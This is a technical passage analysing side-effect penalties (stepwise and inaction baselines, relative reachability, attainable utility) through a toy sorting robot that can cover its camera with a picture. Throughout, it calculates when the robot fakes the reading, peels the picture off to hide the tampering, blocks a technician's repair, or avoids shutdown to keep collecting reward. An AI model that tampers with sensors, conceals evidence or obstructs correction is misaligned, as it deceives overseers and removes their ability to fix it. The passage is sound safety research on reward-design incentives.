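A ten-step episode with the sorting robot shows how each baseline treats a fake. A program computes the whole reward from one camera image at the end of step 5. The picture has a one-in-ten chance of having slipped at that moment, so the fake still earns 9 on average. Sorting an item takes one step, as does putting up the picture. The robot can also peel the picture off, although the relative-reachability figures assumed it could not. Nothing in the room changes unless the robot acts, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same.

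Under both, the penalty compares the world after every step with the same untouched room, so a lasting change is penalized again each time. The robot therefore waits as long as it can before acting. If it sorts during steps 3, 4 and 5, the deviation is 0.25 at step 3, 0.5 at step 4 and 0.75 at each of the six steps from step 5 on, for a total of 5.25. A picture that goes up at step 5 and stays there adds a penalty of 0.25 at each of those six steps, or 1.5 in total. If the robot peels it off at step 6, the picture's total is only 0.25.

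The stepwise baseline penalizes each action once. When the picture is already up, doing nothing leaves it up, so the actual state matches the baseline and the penalty is zero. Peeling it off is a new change, which adds another penalty of 0.25.

The table adds a penalty that compares only the last state of the episode with the starting state.

| Penalty | Sort | Picture left up | Picture removed at step 6 | Weights at which the robot fakes |
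|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state or inaction, at every step | 5.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 to 36 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 to 36 |
| Final state only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | Above 1.33 |

Applying the penalty at every step hurts honest work most, because the sorted items stay sorted, while the robot can take the picture down. At a weight of 4, for example, the robot loses 11 points overall by sorting, gains 3 by putting up the picture and leaving it there, and gains 8 by putting it up and later removing it. The penalty therefore favours tampering that is no longer visible when someone inspects the camera.

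Researchers call this kind of reversal "offsetting". The agent undoes the effects of its own actions to reduce the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated it with a vase on a conveyor belt, where the agent earned 50 points for taking the vase off the belt before it fell and broke. With the inaction baseline and most of the deviation measures they tried, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. If the sorting robot could unsort its items, it would have the same incentive to undo its honest work.

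*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to remove this incentive. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent left the vase safely off the belt under every penalty that used this baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it because it penalizes each effect only once and gives inaction no penalty. The stepwise baseline removes the sorting robot's reason to hide the picture, but the penalty for sorting is still three times the penalty for faking.

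### Penalties on the final state

Many temporary disturbances are harmless, so a designer might prefer to charge only for what remains at the end. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, proposed such a design, the distance-impact penalty, which gave good results in gridworlds. As Naiff and Goel present it, the measured impact of a step is

$$\gamma\, d(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) - d(s_t, b_t),$$

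where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step it has to wait for them. An increase in the distance from the baseline costs the agent points, and a decrease earns points back. Write $d_t$ for the distance at step $t$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted charges add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t\right) = \gamma^T d_T - d_0,$$

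because each intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent starts at the baseline, so $d_0$ is zero and only the final distance matters.

With $\gamma = 1$, the robot loses 0.25 (times the weight) when it puts the picture up and gets the same amount back when it peels the picture off. It keeps the reward from step 5. A brief fake therefore has no net penalty, and raising the weight above 1.33 only makes the robot prefer the fake to sorting.

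SafeLife's training penalty works in much the same way, since the agent gets its $\lambda$ back when it resets a cell. The benchmark also has a separate safety score that the agent never sees during training. This score compares the final board with the board as it would have been without the agent, so it would also miss a disturbance that the agent had fully reversed. A designer who trained with one of these measures and checked the result with the other would have no evidence that the fake had happened.

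SafeLife's reward suggests a partial remedy. The agent gains points when it completes a goal and loses them if the goal comes undone, so its total depends mostly on the final board. If the sorting robot's reward worked this way, and the program still read the camera at step 10, the robot would lose its 9 points by peeling off the picture. It would have to leave the picture up to keep them, and the final-state penalty would then count the picture. The robot would still fake at weights from 2 to 36, but weights above 36 would deter it.

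### Repairs and interference

The starting-state and inaction baselines differ when something other than the agent can change the world. An agent penalized for any departure from the starting state has a reason to prevent changes that people or natural processes would cause, which researchers call interference. Krakovna and colleagues tested for it in a gridworld sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a belt towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as fast without touching the dish. Under starting-state penalties based on relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. Under both inaction baselines, it left the dish alone almost every time.

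In SafeLife, some levels contain spawners, cells that keep producing new life at random. Wainwright and Eckersley found that agents with the starting-state penalty would destroy the spawners to prevent new patterns from appearing.

The penalized change could be a repair to the sensor. Suppose the sorting robot's lens is dirty at the start, and a technician is due to clean it at step 2. Once she does, the lens no longer matches its starting state, and the robot loses 0.25 times the weight at each of the nine remaining steps. It could avoid this penalty by parking in the doorway to block her, which changes none of the four features. At a weight of 1, blocking her saves 2.25 points, even if the clean lens would not have affected the robot's reward. Recalibrating the camera would be penalized in the same way if the description included the camera's settings.

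With either inaction baseline, the technician's work is part of the baseline, so the robot is penalised for blocking her and not for letting her work. Even with a starting-state baseline, the penalty favours removing a picture that the robot put up itself, because removal restores the starting state. The robot may still have an incentive to keep the picture for the reward it brings.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether starting-state agents resist human correction more generally, so the choice of baseline alone evidently does not determine the outcome. Turner and colleagues tested an agent that could disable an off-switch before the switch ended the episode. Under a starting-state version of their attainable-utility penalty, the agent left the switch alone only at penalty weights above 1, and at those weights it did not go to its goal either. In a similar environment,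 Krakovna and colleagues found that every starting-state penalty kept the agent from touching the switch, probably because disabling it was irreversible.

Inaction baselines also have a weakness when a sensor needs upkeep. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. A stepwise penalty would not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. If a camera lens fogs up unless the robot wipes it, both inaction baselines contain a fogged lens, so the robot incurs a penalty for wiping the lens but not for neglecting it. If the program gives a blurred image a high score, the robot can then corrupt its reward by leaving the lens alone. The starting-state baseline does better here because it penalizes the fog.

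### Fakes that take effect later

The stepwise baseline in its basic form misses delayed effects. Suppose the robot winds up a mechanical arm at step 1, and the arm swings the picture over the lens at step 5. Winding the arm changes none of the listed features. By step 5 the arm is already moving, so the picture would cover the lens in the baseline too, even if the robot did nothing at that step. The penalty for the fake is therefore zero at any weight. The ordinary inaction baseline does penalize the fake, because the arm would never have moved if the robot had done nothing from the start.

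The usual correction is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The penalty compares the forecast after the agent's action with the forecast after doing nothing instead. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later time, step 9 in their experiments. For the sorting robot, a check at step 9 would detect the arm but miss a picture that was held up by weak glue and fell off at step 8.

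Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all future steps, weighting the step $k$ steps ahead by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. Applied to the share of features, this average gives a fake that starts after $k$ steps and lasts indefinitely an impact of $0.25\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a delay of 100 steps, the impact falls from 0.25 to about 0.09. An agent that discounts its reward at the same rate gains nothing by waiting, since the reward from the fake shrinks in the same proportion. But the sorting robot adds up its rewards without discounting, so the delay would raise the penalty weight needed to deter the fake from 36 to about 98.

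A penalty can also miss the delayed effect when it passes through a person. A contributor to the forum discussion *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* observes that if a penalty ignores human reactions to an agent's actions, the agent has an incentive to channel its effects through people. The sorting robot could persuade a technician to point the camera at a display of sorted items, and the penalty would not attribute the new view to the robot.

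Krakovna has described a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting that remains even with a perfect forecast. Lindner and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty with rollouts penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not cancel the penalty. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, but also to put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt.

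With sensors, the same physical act can be desirable or undesirable offsetting. Suppose an honest robot bumps the camera while sorting, and a loose cloth starts to slide towards the lens. Under the inaction baseline, the robot reduces its penalty by catching the cloth, which is what the designer wants. But a robot that has fooled the camera with a picture can also reduce its penalty by peeling the picture off after collecting the reward, which conceals the tampering. The stepwise baseline with rollouts gives the robot no incentive to hide the picture, but it penalizes the honest robot for the cloth when it bumps the camera and again if it catches the cloth. It would likewise penalize a robot twice for winding up the arm and then stopping it.

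Krakovna's proposed solution is to allow offsetting and to give reward in every state where the task is complete, so that an agent that undid its own work would lose reward. Suppose the sorting robot's program gives $r$ points for each step at which the camera shows sorted items. The picture earns $0.9r$ per step on average and incurs a penalty of $0.25\lambda$. The robot therefore has no reason to take the picture down unless $\lambda$ exceeds $3.6r$, and above that weight it would have had no reason to put the picture up. The result is a fake that stays on the lens, where a person could find it, instead of a brief, hidden one.

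Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to the proposal. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore the side effects of staying in the rewarded states. Some tasks have no distinct state of completion. Reward that continues after the task is done also gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down. If the reward comes from a picture on the lens, the robot has the same reason to stop anyone from removing the picture, and it gains $0.9r - 0.25\lambda$ for each step of delay.

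## How relative reachability prices a faked sensor

Counting changed features gives a change the same impact whether or not the agent could undo it. Relative reachability, the source of the impacts of 0.875 and 0.5 used earlier, instead measures what a change rules out. Krakovna and colleagues define it as the average, over all states, of how much less reachable each one has become than it would be from the baseline:

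$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

where

- $S$ is the set of all possible states and $|S|$ is their number;
- $s_t$ is the actual state and $s'_t$ is the baseline state;
- $R(x; y)$ is the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$.

Taking the maximum with zero penalizes the agent for every state it has made harder to reach, without rewarding it for making other states easier to reach.

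Reachability has two versions. The undiscounted version is the probability that the agent, acting as well as it can, ever gets from $x$ to $y$. In a world without chance, this is 1 or 0. The discounted version is $\gamma_r^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps from $x$ to $y$ and $\gamma_r$ is a number slightly below 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. The discounted version also penalizes changes that the agent could reverse, because reversing them takes time.

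### Sixteen states

The sorting robot's four yes-or-no features give $2^4 = 16$ states, and the robot can reach all of them at the start. Without discounting, a plan's impact is the share of these states that it makes unreachable.

| What the robot has done | States it can still reach | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 0 |
| Sorted all three items | 2 | 14/16 = 0.875 |
| Covered the lens permanently | 8 | 8/16 = 0.5 |
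| Covered the lens with a removable picture | 16 | 0 |

After sorting, only the lens can still change, which leaves two states. After a permanent picture, the three items can still change, which leaves eight. (These figures, and the others below for this robot, are calculations from the published formula. Krakovna and colleagues work through a similar case with two vases, where breaking one puts two of the four states out of reach.)

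The stepwise baseline gives the same total for sorting. Sorting the first item cuts the reachable states from 16 to 8, an impact of 1/2. The second item adds 1/4 and the third adds 1/8, for a total of 0.875. Without discounting, and in a room where nothing changes unless the robot acts, the stepwise penalties always add up to the overall loss of reachability. The robot therefore can't reduce the penalty for a permanent fake by splitting it into small steps.

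Each permanent change to an independent yes-or-no feature halves the number of reachable states, so $k$ such changes have an impact of $1 - 2^{-k}$. The impact of the robot's honest work stays below 1 however much it does, while a permanent change to the lens alone has an impact of 1/2. If impact were the number of changed features, sorting a hundred items would have a hundred times the impact of covering the lens. By the reward-to-impact rule, a permanent fake that earns less than half the honest reward is never the best plan under relative reachability. The sorting robot's picture earns 90% of the honest reward, so this limit does not rule it out.

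The halving also weakens the protection against ordinary side effects. Breaking the vase while sorting, for 1 extra point as before, raises the impact from 7/8 to 15/16, so only a weight above 16 would deter it. But sorting stops being worthwhile at 11.4, so no weight makes the robot sort carefully. Krakovna's 2018 introduction for the Future of Life Institute presents relative reachability as a way to prevent the "what the hell effect", in which an agent that has done one irreversible thing has no reason to avoid others. In this room the effect is weaker but still present, since each further change adds half as much impact as the one before.

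### A picture the robot can take down

The removable picture has no impact at all under the undiscounted measure. The robot therefore uses it at every weight above 1.14.

Discounting adds a small charge for the time that removal takes. If peeling off the picture takes one step, every state with a clear lens becomes one step more distant, and the impact is

$$\frac{(1-\gamma_r)(1+\gamma_r)^3}{16} \approx 0.005 \quad\text{for } \gamma_r = 0.99.$$

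Sorting has an impact of about 0.86 under the same discount, so the robot covers the lens at penalty weights from about 1.2 to about 1,800. If peeling off the picture took ten steps, the upper limit would fall to about 190. Steeper discounting lowers the limit further, but with $\gamma_r = 0.5$, covering the lens is still worthwhile up to a weight of about 85, while sorting is worthwhile up to 33.

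The penalty is lower for the fake picture than for sorting the items because sorting is irreversible. If the robot could also unsort the items, the undiscounted penalty would never be lower for the picture.

| | Sorting is permanent | Robot can unsort items |
|---|---|---|
| Picture is permanent | Fakes at weights from 2.67 to 18 | Sorts at every weight |
| Picture is removable | Fakes at every weight above 1.14 | Sorts at every weight |

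Reachability also depends on the agent's abilities. If the robot could not remove the picture, the formula would treat it as permanent, even if a technician could remove it in seconds. A more dexterous robot would receive a smaller penalty for the same fake. The agents that Krakovna and colleagues trained learned from their past moves which states they could reach, so a robot trained this way would treat the picture as permanent until the first time it peeled one off.

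Reversibility remains a common test for the actions of language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do*, a 2026 paper on tool use, lists reachability penalties among the forerunners of this work. *POLAR* (2026), a system for preventing risky tool calls, gives each call a reversibility score based on what could undo it. A call with an inverse can score highly, while one that irreversibly consumes something or has an external side effect scores zero. Under these rules, paying an invoice could score zero, while changing its status from "unpaid" to "paid" could score highly because the agent can change it back. *POLAR* does not reduce an agent's reward for low scores, but if a designer did, an agent rewarded for invoices marked as paid would have a reason to edit the status instead of paying.

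### Describing the camera in more detail

A designer can raise the penalty for a permanent fake by describing the camera with more features. Suppose the picture permanently changes four camera features: it covers the lens, leaves glue on the glass, breaks a seal and spoils the focus. With the three items, that makes seven features and 128 states. Covering the lens leaves 8 states reachable, an impact of 15/16, while sorting leaves 16, an impact of 7/8. Covering the lens now earns less reward and has a higher impact than sorting, so the robot sorts at every weight below 11.4.

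This works only if the robot could have changed the four camera features separately. If they always change together, the extra combinations were never reachable, so the robot cannot lose them. The penalty is then 8/128 for covering the lens and 14/128 for sorting, the same proportion as before. Duplicate features therefore do not protect the sensor, whereas a penalty based on a feature count would increase with every duplicate.

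More detail about the items has less effect. If the designer records each item's shelf, position and orientation, and the robot can change each of these separately but not undo the changes, sorting has an impact of about 0.998. The robot then covers the lens at weights from about 2 to 18, instead of 2.67 to 18. Under a feature count, the same nine features widened the range to 1.25 to 90.

Including some details in the state makes every action irreversible. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner responds to a critic who imagines a student recording every action in a blog that nobody reads. Including the blog in the state turns the map of possible states into a tree whose branches never rejoin. The critic was discussing power, a related measure of an agent's options. Turner disputes that such modelling choices are arbitrary. With relative reachability and a stepwise baseline, such a log would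 give all actions at a given step the same penalty, whatever they did. The picture would still have an advantage, because it takes one action and sorting takes three.

A permanent record of the reading that set the reward would remove this advantage. Suppose the state includes the stored camera image, and the penalty compares the end of the episode with the inaction baseline. If the robot does nothing, the stored image shows unsorted items. Once the robot has produced an image of sorted items, honestly or not, it can never reach a state that contains the unsorted image. Of the 32 states, 16 remain reachable under inaction, and the robot loses access to all 16 whether it sorts the items or successfully fakes the image with the removable picture. Both actions therefore have an impact of 1/2, and the robot sorts at every weight below 20. But it has then lost access to every state the penalty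 counts, so breaking a vase as well would add no penalty.

Krakovna told AXRP that she wanted the coarsest state representation that still captured the differences people care about. Few people care for its own sake whether a lens is covered, so a designer who followed this rule could leave the lens out of the representation. Covering it with a picture would then count as having no impact.

### Weighting the states

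If relative reachability counts all states equally, it cannot distinguish protecting a sensor from corrupting it. Suppose the robot could either cover the lens permanently or fit a permanent guard that keeps it clear. With three possible conditions for the lens (open, covered and guarded), there are 24 states. Each action leaves 8 of them reachable, so both have an impact of two-thirds.

Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem at a chemical plant. An AI is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Changing the penalty weight does not help, because a high weight shuts down the plant and a lower one leaves the risk of toxic waste. They conclude that a deviation measure needs some notion of value and that specifying it is an open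 problem.

Deciding what counts as reversible can require a value judgement. In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that kicks a bucket of water into a pool. If people care only about the amount of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If they need the exact balance of salts, the kick is much harder to undo, and if the water has sentimental value, nothing can replace it. Armstrong adds that the robot can't just avoid the bucket in every case, because nearly every action destroys something that someone could value. Similarly, a faint smudge that the picture leaves on a camera might be irrelevant or might ruin every later measurement.

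Krakovna replied that a designer can weight the reachable states. The 2018 paper had already suggested this, with weights learned from human feedback. The original formula counts desirable and undesirable states equally. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes relative reachability as protecting access to "desirable states", which is true only of the weighted version.

Weighting the states can make the penalty for a permanent picture larger than the penalty for sorting. Suppose the designer gives a weight of 8 to each of the two states in which all three items are sorted, and a weight of 1 to each of the other fourteen. Of the total weight of 30, sorting forfeits 14/30, or about 0.47, and the permanent picture forfeits 15/30, or 0.5. The robot then sorts at every $\lambda$ below about 21.

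The designer can choose these weights without knowing anything about the lens, but she has to put more than half the total on the finished task. The penalty then partly specifies the task, which the reward is supposed to do. Krakovna also suggested inferring people's preferences from the starting state. In the sorting robot's room, the starting state has a clear lens but also three unsorted items, so this method could lead the designer to protect the wrong arrangement.

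Human feedback can set the wrong weights if people judge states from the camera's images. All eight covered-lens states would look sorted, so people would give each of them a weight of 8. The penalty would then be only 15/79 (about 0.19) for the permanent picture and 63/79 (about 0.80) for sorting.

Under the undiscounted measure, the removable picture incurs no penalty whatever the weights, because it leaves every state reachable and each weight multiplies a loss of zero.

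### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in small gridworlds with agents that learned a value for every action in every state. The table gives the results, averaged over 20 random seeds, for the truncated version in the formula above, which counts only losses of reachability.

| Gridworld and behaviour to avoid | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
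|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: taking the dish off the belt | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase, discounted: putting the vase back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Vase, undiscounted: putting the vase back on the belt | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Box: pushing the box into a corner | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The two rows for the vase differ because the agent could reverse the move that took the vase off the belt. The undiscounted measure did not penalize this move, so the agent had nothing to gain by undoing it. Leaving the vase off the belt is good behaviour in the vase world, but not penalizing reversible moves also lets the sorting robot use a removable picture without penalty.

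The box test shows the advantage of relative reachability over unreachability, a simpler measure that depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. Any push made getting back impossible, so an agent with the simpler penalty took the shortest route and left the box in the corner. Relative reachability penalized the corner more heavily because leaving the box there ruled out more positions for it.

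For the sorting robot, this lack of sensitivity can help. If the penalty compares only the end of the episode with the start, unreachability gives both sorting and a permanent picture an impact of 1, and the robot sorts at every penalty weight below 10. But with a stepwise baseline, sorting has an impact of 3 and the permanent picture has an impact of 1. A removable picture has no impact in either case, unless the designer uses discounting.

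In these experiments, the reward never passed through a sensor that the agent could fake. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on the hidden performance function. A designer who could see true performance would notice that the sorting robot had covered the lens.

The box test comes from the suite by Leike and colleagues, which also includes the tomato gridworld with the bucket. The agent there can step off the bucket, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so neither using the bucket nor watering tomatoes makes any state permanently unreachable. Undiscounted relative reachability would therefore not deter the agent from using the bucket.

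In the 2021 interview, Krakovna said impact measures still needed testing in partially observed environments, where an agent cannot see the whole state. Putting a picture over a camera's lens creates that situation for any program that relies on the camera.

### Keeping future tasks achievable

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues gave the idea a more formal basis in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do other things in the same environment. If the agent breaks a vase, for example, it can't later put flowers in that vase. Their method therefore rewards the agent for remaining able to complete future tasks, each of which is to reach a randomly chosen state.

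Rewarding this ability alone would encourage interference. To prevent that, the method compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that begins the future task from the inaction baseline. The agent gets credit for a task only once both have reached the goal. If the agent needs $n_i$ steps to complete task $i$ and the reference agent needs $n'_i$, the extra reward at the end of the current task is

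$$\frac{\beta}{|S|}\sum_i \gamma^{\max(n_i,\, n'_i)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In a world without chance, each term can be rewritten as

$$\gamma^{\max(n_i,\, n'_i)} = \gamma^{n'_i} - \max\big(\gamma^{n'_i} - \gamma^{n_i},\ 0\big).$$

The first part depends only on the baseline, so the agent cannot influence it. The second part, averaged over all tasks, is relative reachability. The future-task reward therefore creates the same incentives as the penalty. If this reward applies once, at the end of the episode and without discounting, the sorting robot again prefers the permanent picture when $\beta$ is between 2.67 and 18.

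The rule for choosing $\beta$ can determine whether the robot tampers with its sensor. Krakovna and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest one at which the agent still earned its full reward on the current task. They accepted 90% of the full reward for agents that estimated future rewards with a neural network. For the sorting robot with a permanent picture, the stricter rule would select $\beta = 1$, and the robot would sort. The looser rule would select $\beta = 10$, and the robot would cover the lens, because the picture earns exactly 90% of the reward for sorting. Even the stricter rule would fail if the picture earned the full 10 points.

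In the experiments, which again had no fakeable sensor, exact calculation of the future-task reward eliminated interference and side effects in every gridworld where it was feasible. In one of these, the agent had to collect coins past two boxes. Like sorting, the task was irreversible, because coins disappeared when the agent took them. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state lost that ability when it took its first coin, and then left both boxes stuck. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and the neural-network version averaged 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

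These methods are generally hard to scale. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, point out that the computation needed to estimate every reachability grows with the square of the number of states. The neural-network agents avoided this by drawing future tasks from a store of 100 states they had already encountered. In a large world, a robot that spent most of its training with the lens covered could fill this store with covered-lens states, so a permanent picture would seem to rule out few future tasks.

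### Future tasks judged through the same camera

In the 2020 method, a future task is complete when the world reaches the goal state. Suppose that completion depended on the camera's image instead, as it does for the current task. The goal of each future task would then be one of the eight images that the three items can produce, and the robot would complete the task by making the camera record that image.

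| Available fake | Impact of the fake, judged by the true state | Impact of the fake, judged by the camera | Impact of sorting, judged by the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent picture of sorted items | 1/2 | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| One removable picture of sorted items | 0 | 0 | 7/8 |
| A permanent screen that can show any image | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Judging tasks through the camera increases the penalty for putting up the permanent picture. Once the picture is up, the camera can record only sorted items, so the robot loses seven of the eight possible tasks. Sorting loses the same seven, so the robot sorts at every weight below 11.4. In effect, the robot has a reason to keep the camera working because it will need the camera to earn reward later.

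The removable picture keeps its advantage because the robot can take it down and produce any of the other images without faking them. At weights above 1.14, the robot still covers the lens.

With the screen, the robot can complete every later task without touching the items, so neither covering the lens nor sorting incurs a penalty. The robot would still sort, because sorting earns 10 points and the screen earns 9, but if the screen earned 12, no penalty weight would deter the robot from using it. The penalty would also no longer deter the robot from damaging the rest of the room. If it broke the vase, it could still complete the later task of putting flowers in it by showing the camera a picture of a vase full of flowers.

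## How attainable-utility penalties price a faked sensor

Attainable utility is the most reward an agent could obtain from a given point under a given reward function. Relative reachability counts the states an agent can still get to, whereas the penalty that Turner and colleagues devised measures how much the agent could still earn. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which have no part in setting the task. The agent then loses points whenever an action changes its attainable utility under any of them. For taking action $a$ in state $s$, it receives

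$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $R$ and $\lambda$ are the reward and the penalty weight as before, and

- $Q_i(s,a)$ is the attainable utility under auxiliary reward $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ and afterwards does whatever earns the most under that reward;
- $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing for one step.

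The formula takes absolute values, so it penalizes gains in attainable utility as much as losses. The denominator scales the penalty so that it doesn't depend on the size of the auxiliary rewards. An action that leaves the agent unable to earn any auxiliary reward therefore has an impact of 1. In the gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used, reaching the goal had this effect because it ended the episode. A goal worth 1 point was therefore worth $1-\lambda$ after the penalty, and the agents never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1.

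Turner and colleagues think of reward design as a repeated exchange in which the designer supplies a reward, the agent optimizes it, and the designer corrects the reward. They hope an agent that can still earn many arbitrary rewards can also still earn the correct one, even if nobody yet knows what that is. Spilling paint in a factory gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor. But the designer can only correct mistakes she notices, and a faked reading makes them harder to notice.

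### Random auxiliary rewards

In the gridworld experiments, the auxiliary rewards were random, with an independent value between 0 and 1 for every state. The same recipe works for the sorting robot's 16 states. Suppose that, under each auxiliary reward, the robot can settle in the best state within its reach, and that travel time doesn't matter. The expected best of $n$ random draws is $n/(n+1)$, so the robot's average attainable utility is

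- $16/17 \approx 0.94$ if it does nothing, since it can reach all 16 states;
- $8/9 \approx 0.89$ after it covers the lens permanently;
- $2/3 \approx 0.67$ after it sorts the items.

Sorting therefore has an impact of about 0.27 and the permanent picture an impact of about 0.05. (These calculations follow *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, which averages the changes over the auxiliary rewards and drops the scaling term.)

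The picture incurs a small penalty because the best of eight random states is nearly as good as the best of sixteen. Sorting has 1.75 times the impact of the picture under relative reachability and 5.25 times under random rewards. With random rewards, the robot fakes the sorting at penalty weights from 4.5 to about 172, compared with 2.67 to 18 under relative reachability. Restoring the scaling term and penalizing each step separately only slightly changes the random-rewards range, which becomes 3.75 to 162.

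Random rewards correct one fault of relative reachability, which adds a smaller penalty for each further irreversible change. With random rewards, each further change adds a larger penalty than the last, because the robot has fewer good states to fall back on. Suppose again that the robot can earn 1 extra point by knocking over a vase while it sorts. Including the vase, there are 32 states. Careful sorting has an impact of 0.17, and sorting that breaks the vase has 0.30. Without the picture, the robot would sort carefully at penalty weights from 7.5 to about 59, whereas relative reachability gave no such range. With the picture available, careful sorting is never the best plan. The robot sorts and breaks the vase at weights up to about 7.3, and uses the picture at higher weights.

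Using only a few auxiliary rewards creates a further risk. Under any one random reward, the best of the 16 states has a covered lens half the time. In those cases the permanent picture adds no penalty, because the robot can still reach the best state. The chance that every auxiliary reward leaves the picture unpenalized, whatever the penalty's weight, is 1 in 2 with one reward, 1 in 32 with five, and about one in a billion with thirty. Turner and colleagues used thirty by default, though they found that five were enough to prevent side effects in their test.

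*Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 forum post in which Turner first proposed the penalty, contains a theorem that any action that changes an agent's ability to earn its own reward must also change its ability to earn some other reward. This seems to guarantee a penalty for tampering, but only if the penalty covers every computable reward function. A designer has to pick a finite set, which may not include a reward that the agent becomes more or less able to earn by faking the sensor.

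A later post, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, notes that the average penalty over random rewards is provably at least as large as the change in the agent's power, which is roughly its average ability to achieve goals. Permanently covering the lens loses the agent a little power, and sorting loses more. The penalty therefore still favours faking the sensor over sorting, even though it tracks power as intended.

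### Rewards that depend on the items or the camera

Designers can also choose the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using what it learned about those tasks to measure the impact of a more ambitious one. The agent would then be careful about vases, messes and equipment without a list of forbidden side effects. They speculate that a few rewards related to the task would be enough even when the agent can't observe everything.

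For the sorting robot, an obvious choice of auxiliary rewards would be rewards for various arrangements of the items. If each of the eight possible arrangements has a random value, sorting lowers the average attainable utility from 8/9 to 1/2, an impact of 0.39. Covering the lens has no impact, because all eight arrangements remain within reach. The robot therefore fakes the sensor reading whenever the penalty weight is above about 2.6. Because these auxiliary rewards concern the same objects as the task, the resulting penalty applies to honest sorting but not to tampering with the sensor.

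The auxiliary rewards could instead depend on what the camera records, with a random value for each of the eight possible images. A permanent picture of sorted items then has the same impact as sorting the items, 0.39, because each leaves only one image available. In this case, the robot sorts at every penalty weight below about 26.

The fake incurs a larger penalty than honest work when some auxiliary rewards depend on the camera for an unrelated job. For example, the robot might earn 1 point under such a reward by photographing the label on each parcel that enters the room. Sorting the items doesn't interfere with this, but a permanent picture over the lens reduces the attainable utility from 1 to 0.

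| Auxiliary rewards | Impact of sorting | Impact of permanent picture | Weights at which the robot fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for reaching each state (relative reachability) | 0.875 | 0.5 | 2.67 to 18 |
| Random values for the 16 states | 0.27 | 0.05 | 4.5 to 172 |
| Random values for the arrangements of items | 0.39 | 0 | Above 2.6 |
| Random values for the camera's images | 0.39 | 0.39 | None |
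| Half for arrangements, half for photographing parcels | 0.19 | 0.5 | None |

The first row belongs in the table because, as Krakovna and colleagues explain, relative reachability is roughly a special case of attainable utility with one reward for each state. The result in the last row doesn't require an even split of the auxiliary rewards. The robot never prefers the picture once slightly more than a quarter of them require photographs of parcels, provided the rest concern the arrangements.

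The designer still has to know which sensor to protect and find a use for it that an agent can't fake. If the robot could hold up pictures of parcel labels, the auxiliary reward for photographing them would be as easy to obtain with a covered lens as with a clear one. A removable picture also has no impact in any row of the table, since the robot can take it down before pursuing an auxiliary reward. The 2020 paper proves more generally that the penalty is small for any action the agent can easily reverse.

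In a 2018 post, Turner defined the auxiliary rewards over the agent's actions and observations, not over the state of the world, and described attainable utility as tracking the agent's ability to "wirehead" each reward. An agent that gains more control over its observations can score higher on many such rewards, so gaining that control counts as impact. But once the agent has that control, it can use it without much changing the scores it could attain.

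### The agent's own reward

The 2018 post also raised the possibility of using the agent's own reward as the only auxiliary reward. Such an agent would try to earn reward without changing its ability to earn it. This seems promising for discouraging tampering, because a fake that increases the observed reward would then have to affect the penalty.

To calculate the penalty, suppose the sorting robot earns 1 point per step once the camera reads "sorted". With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless stream of points starting immediately is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Putting up the picture takes one step, and the points begin on the next, so the attainable utility of faking the reading now is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If the robot waits one step, it can still fake the reading on the next, so its attainable utility is $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$.

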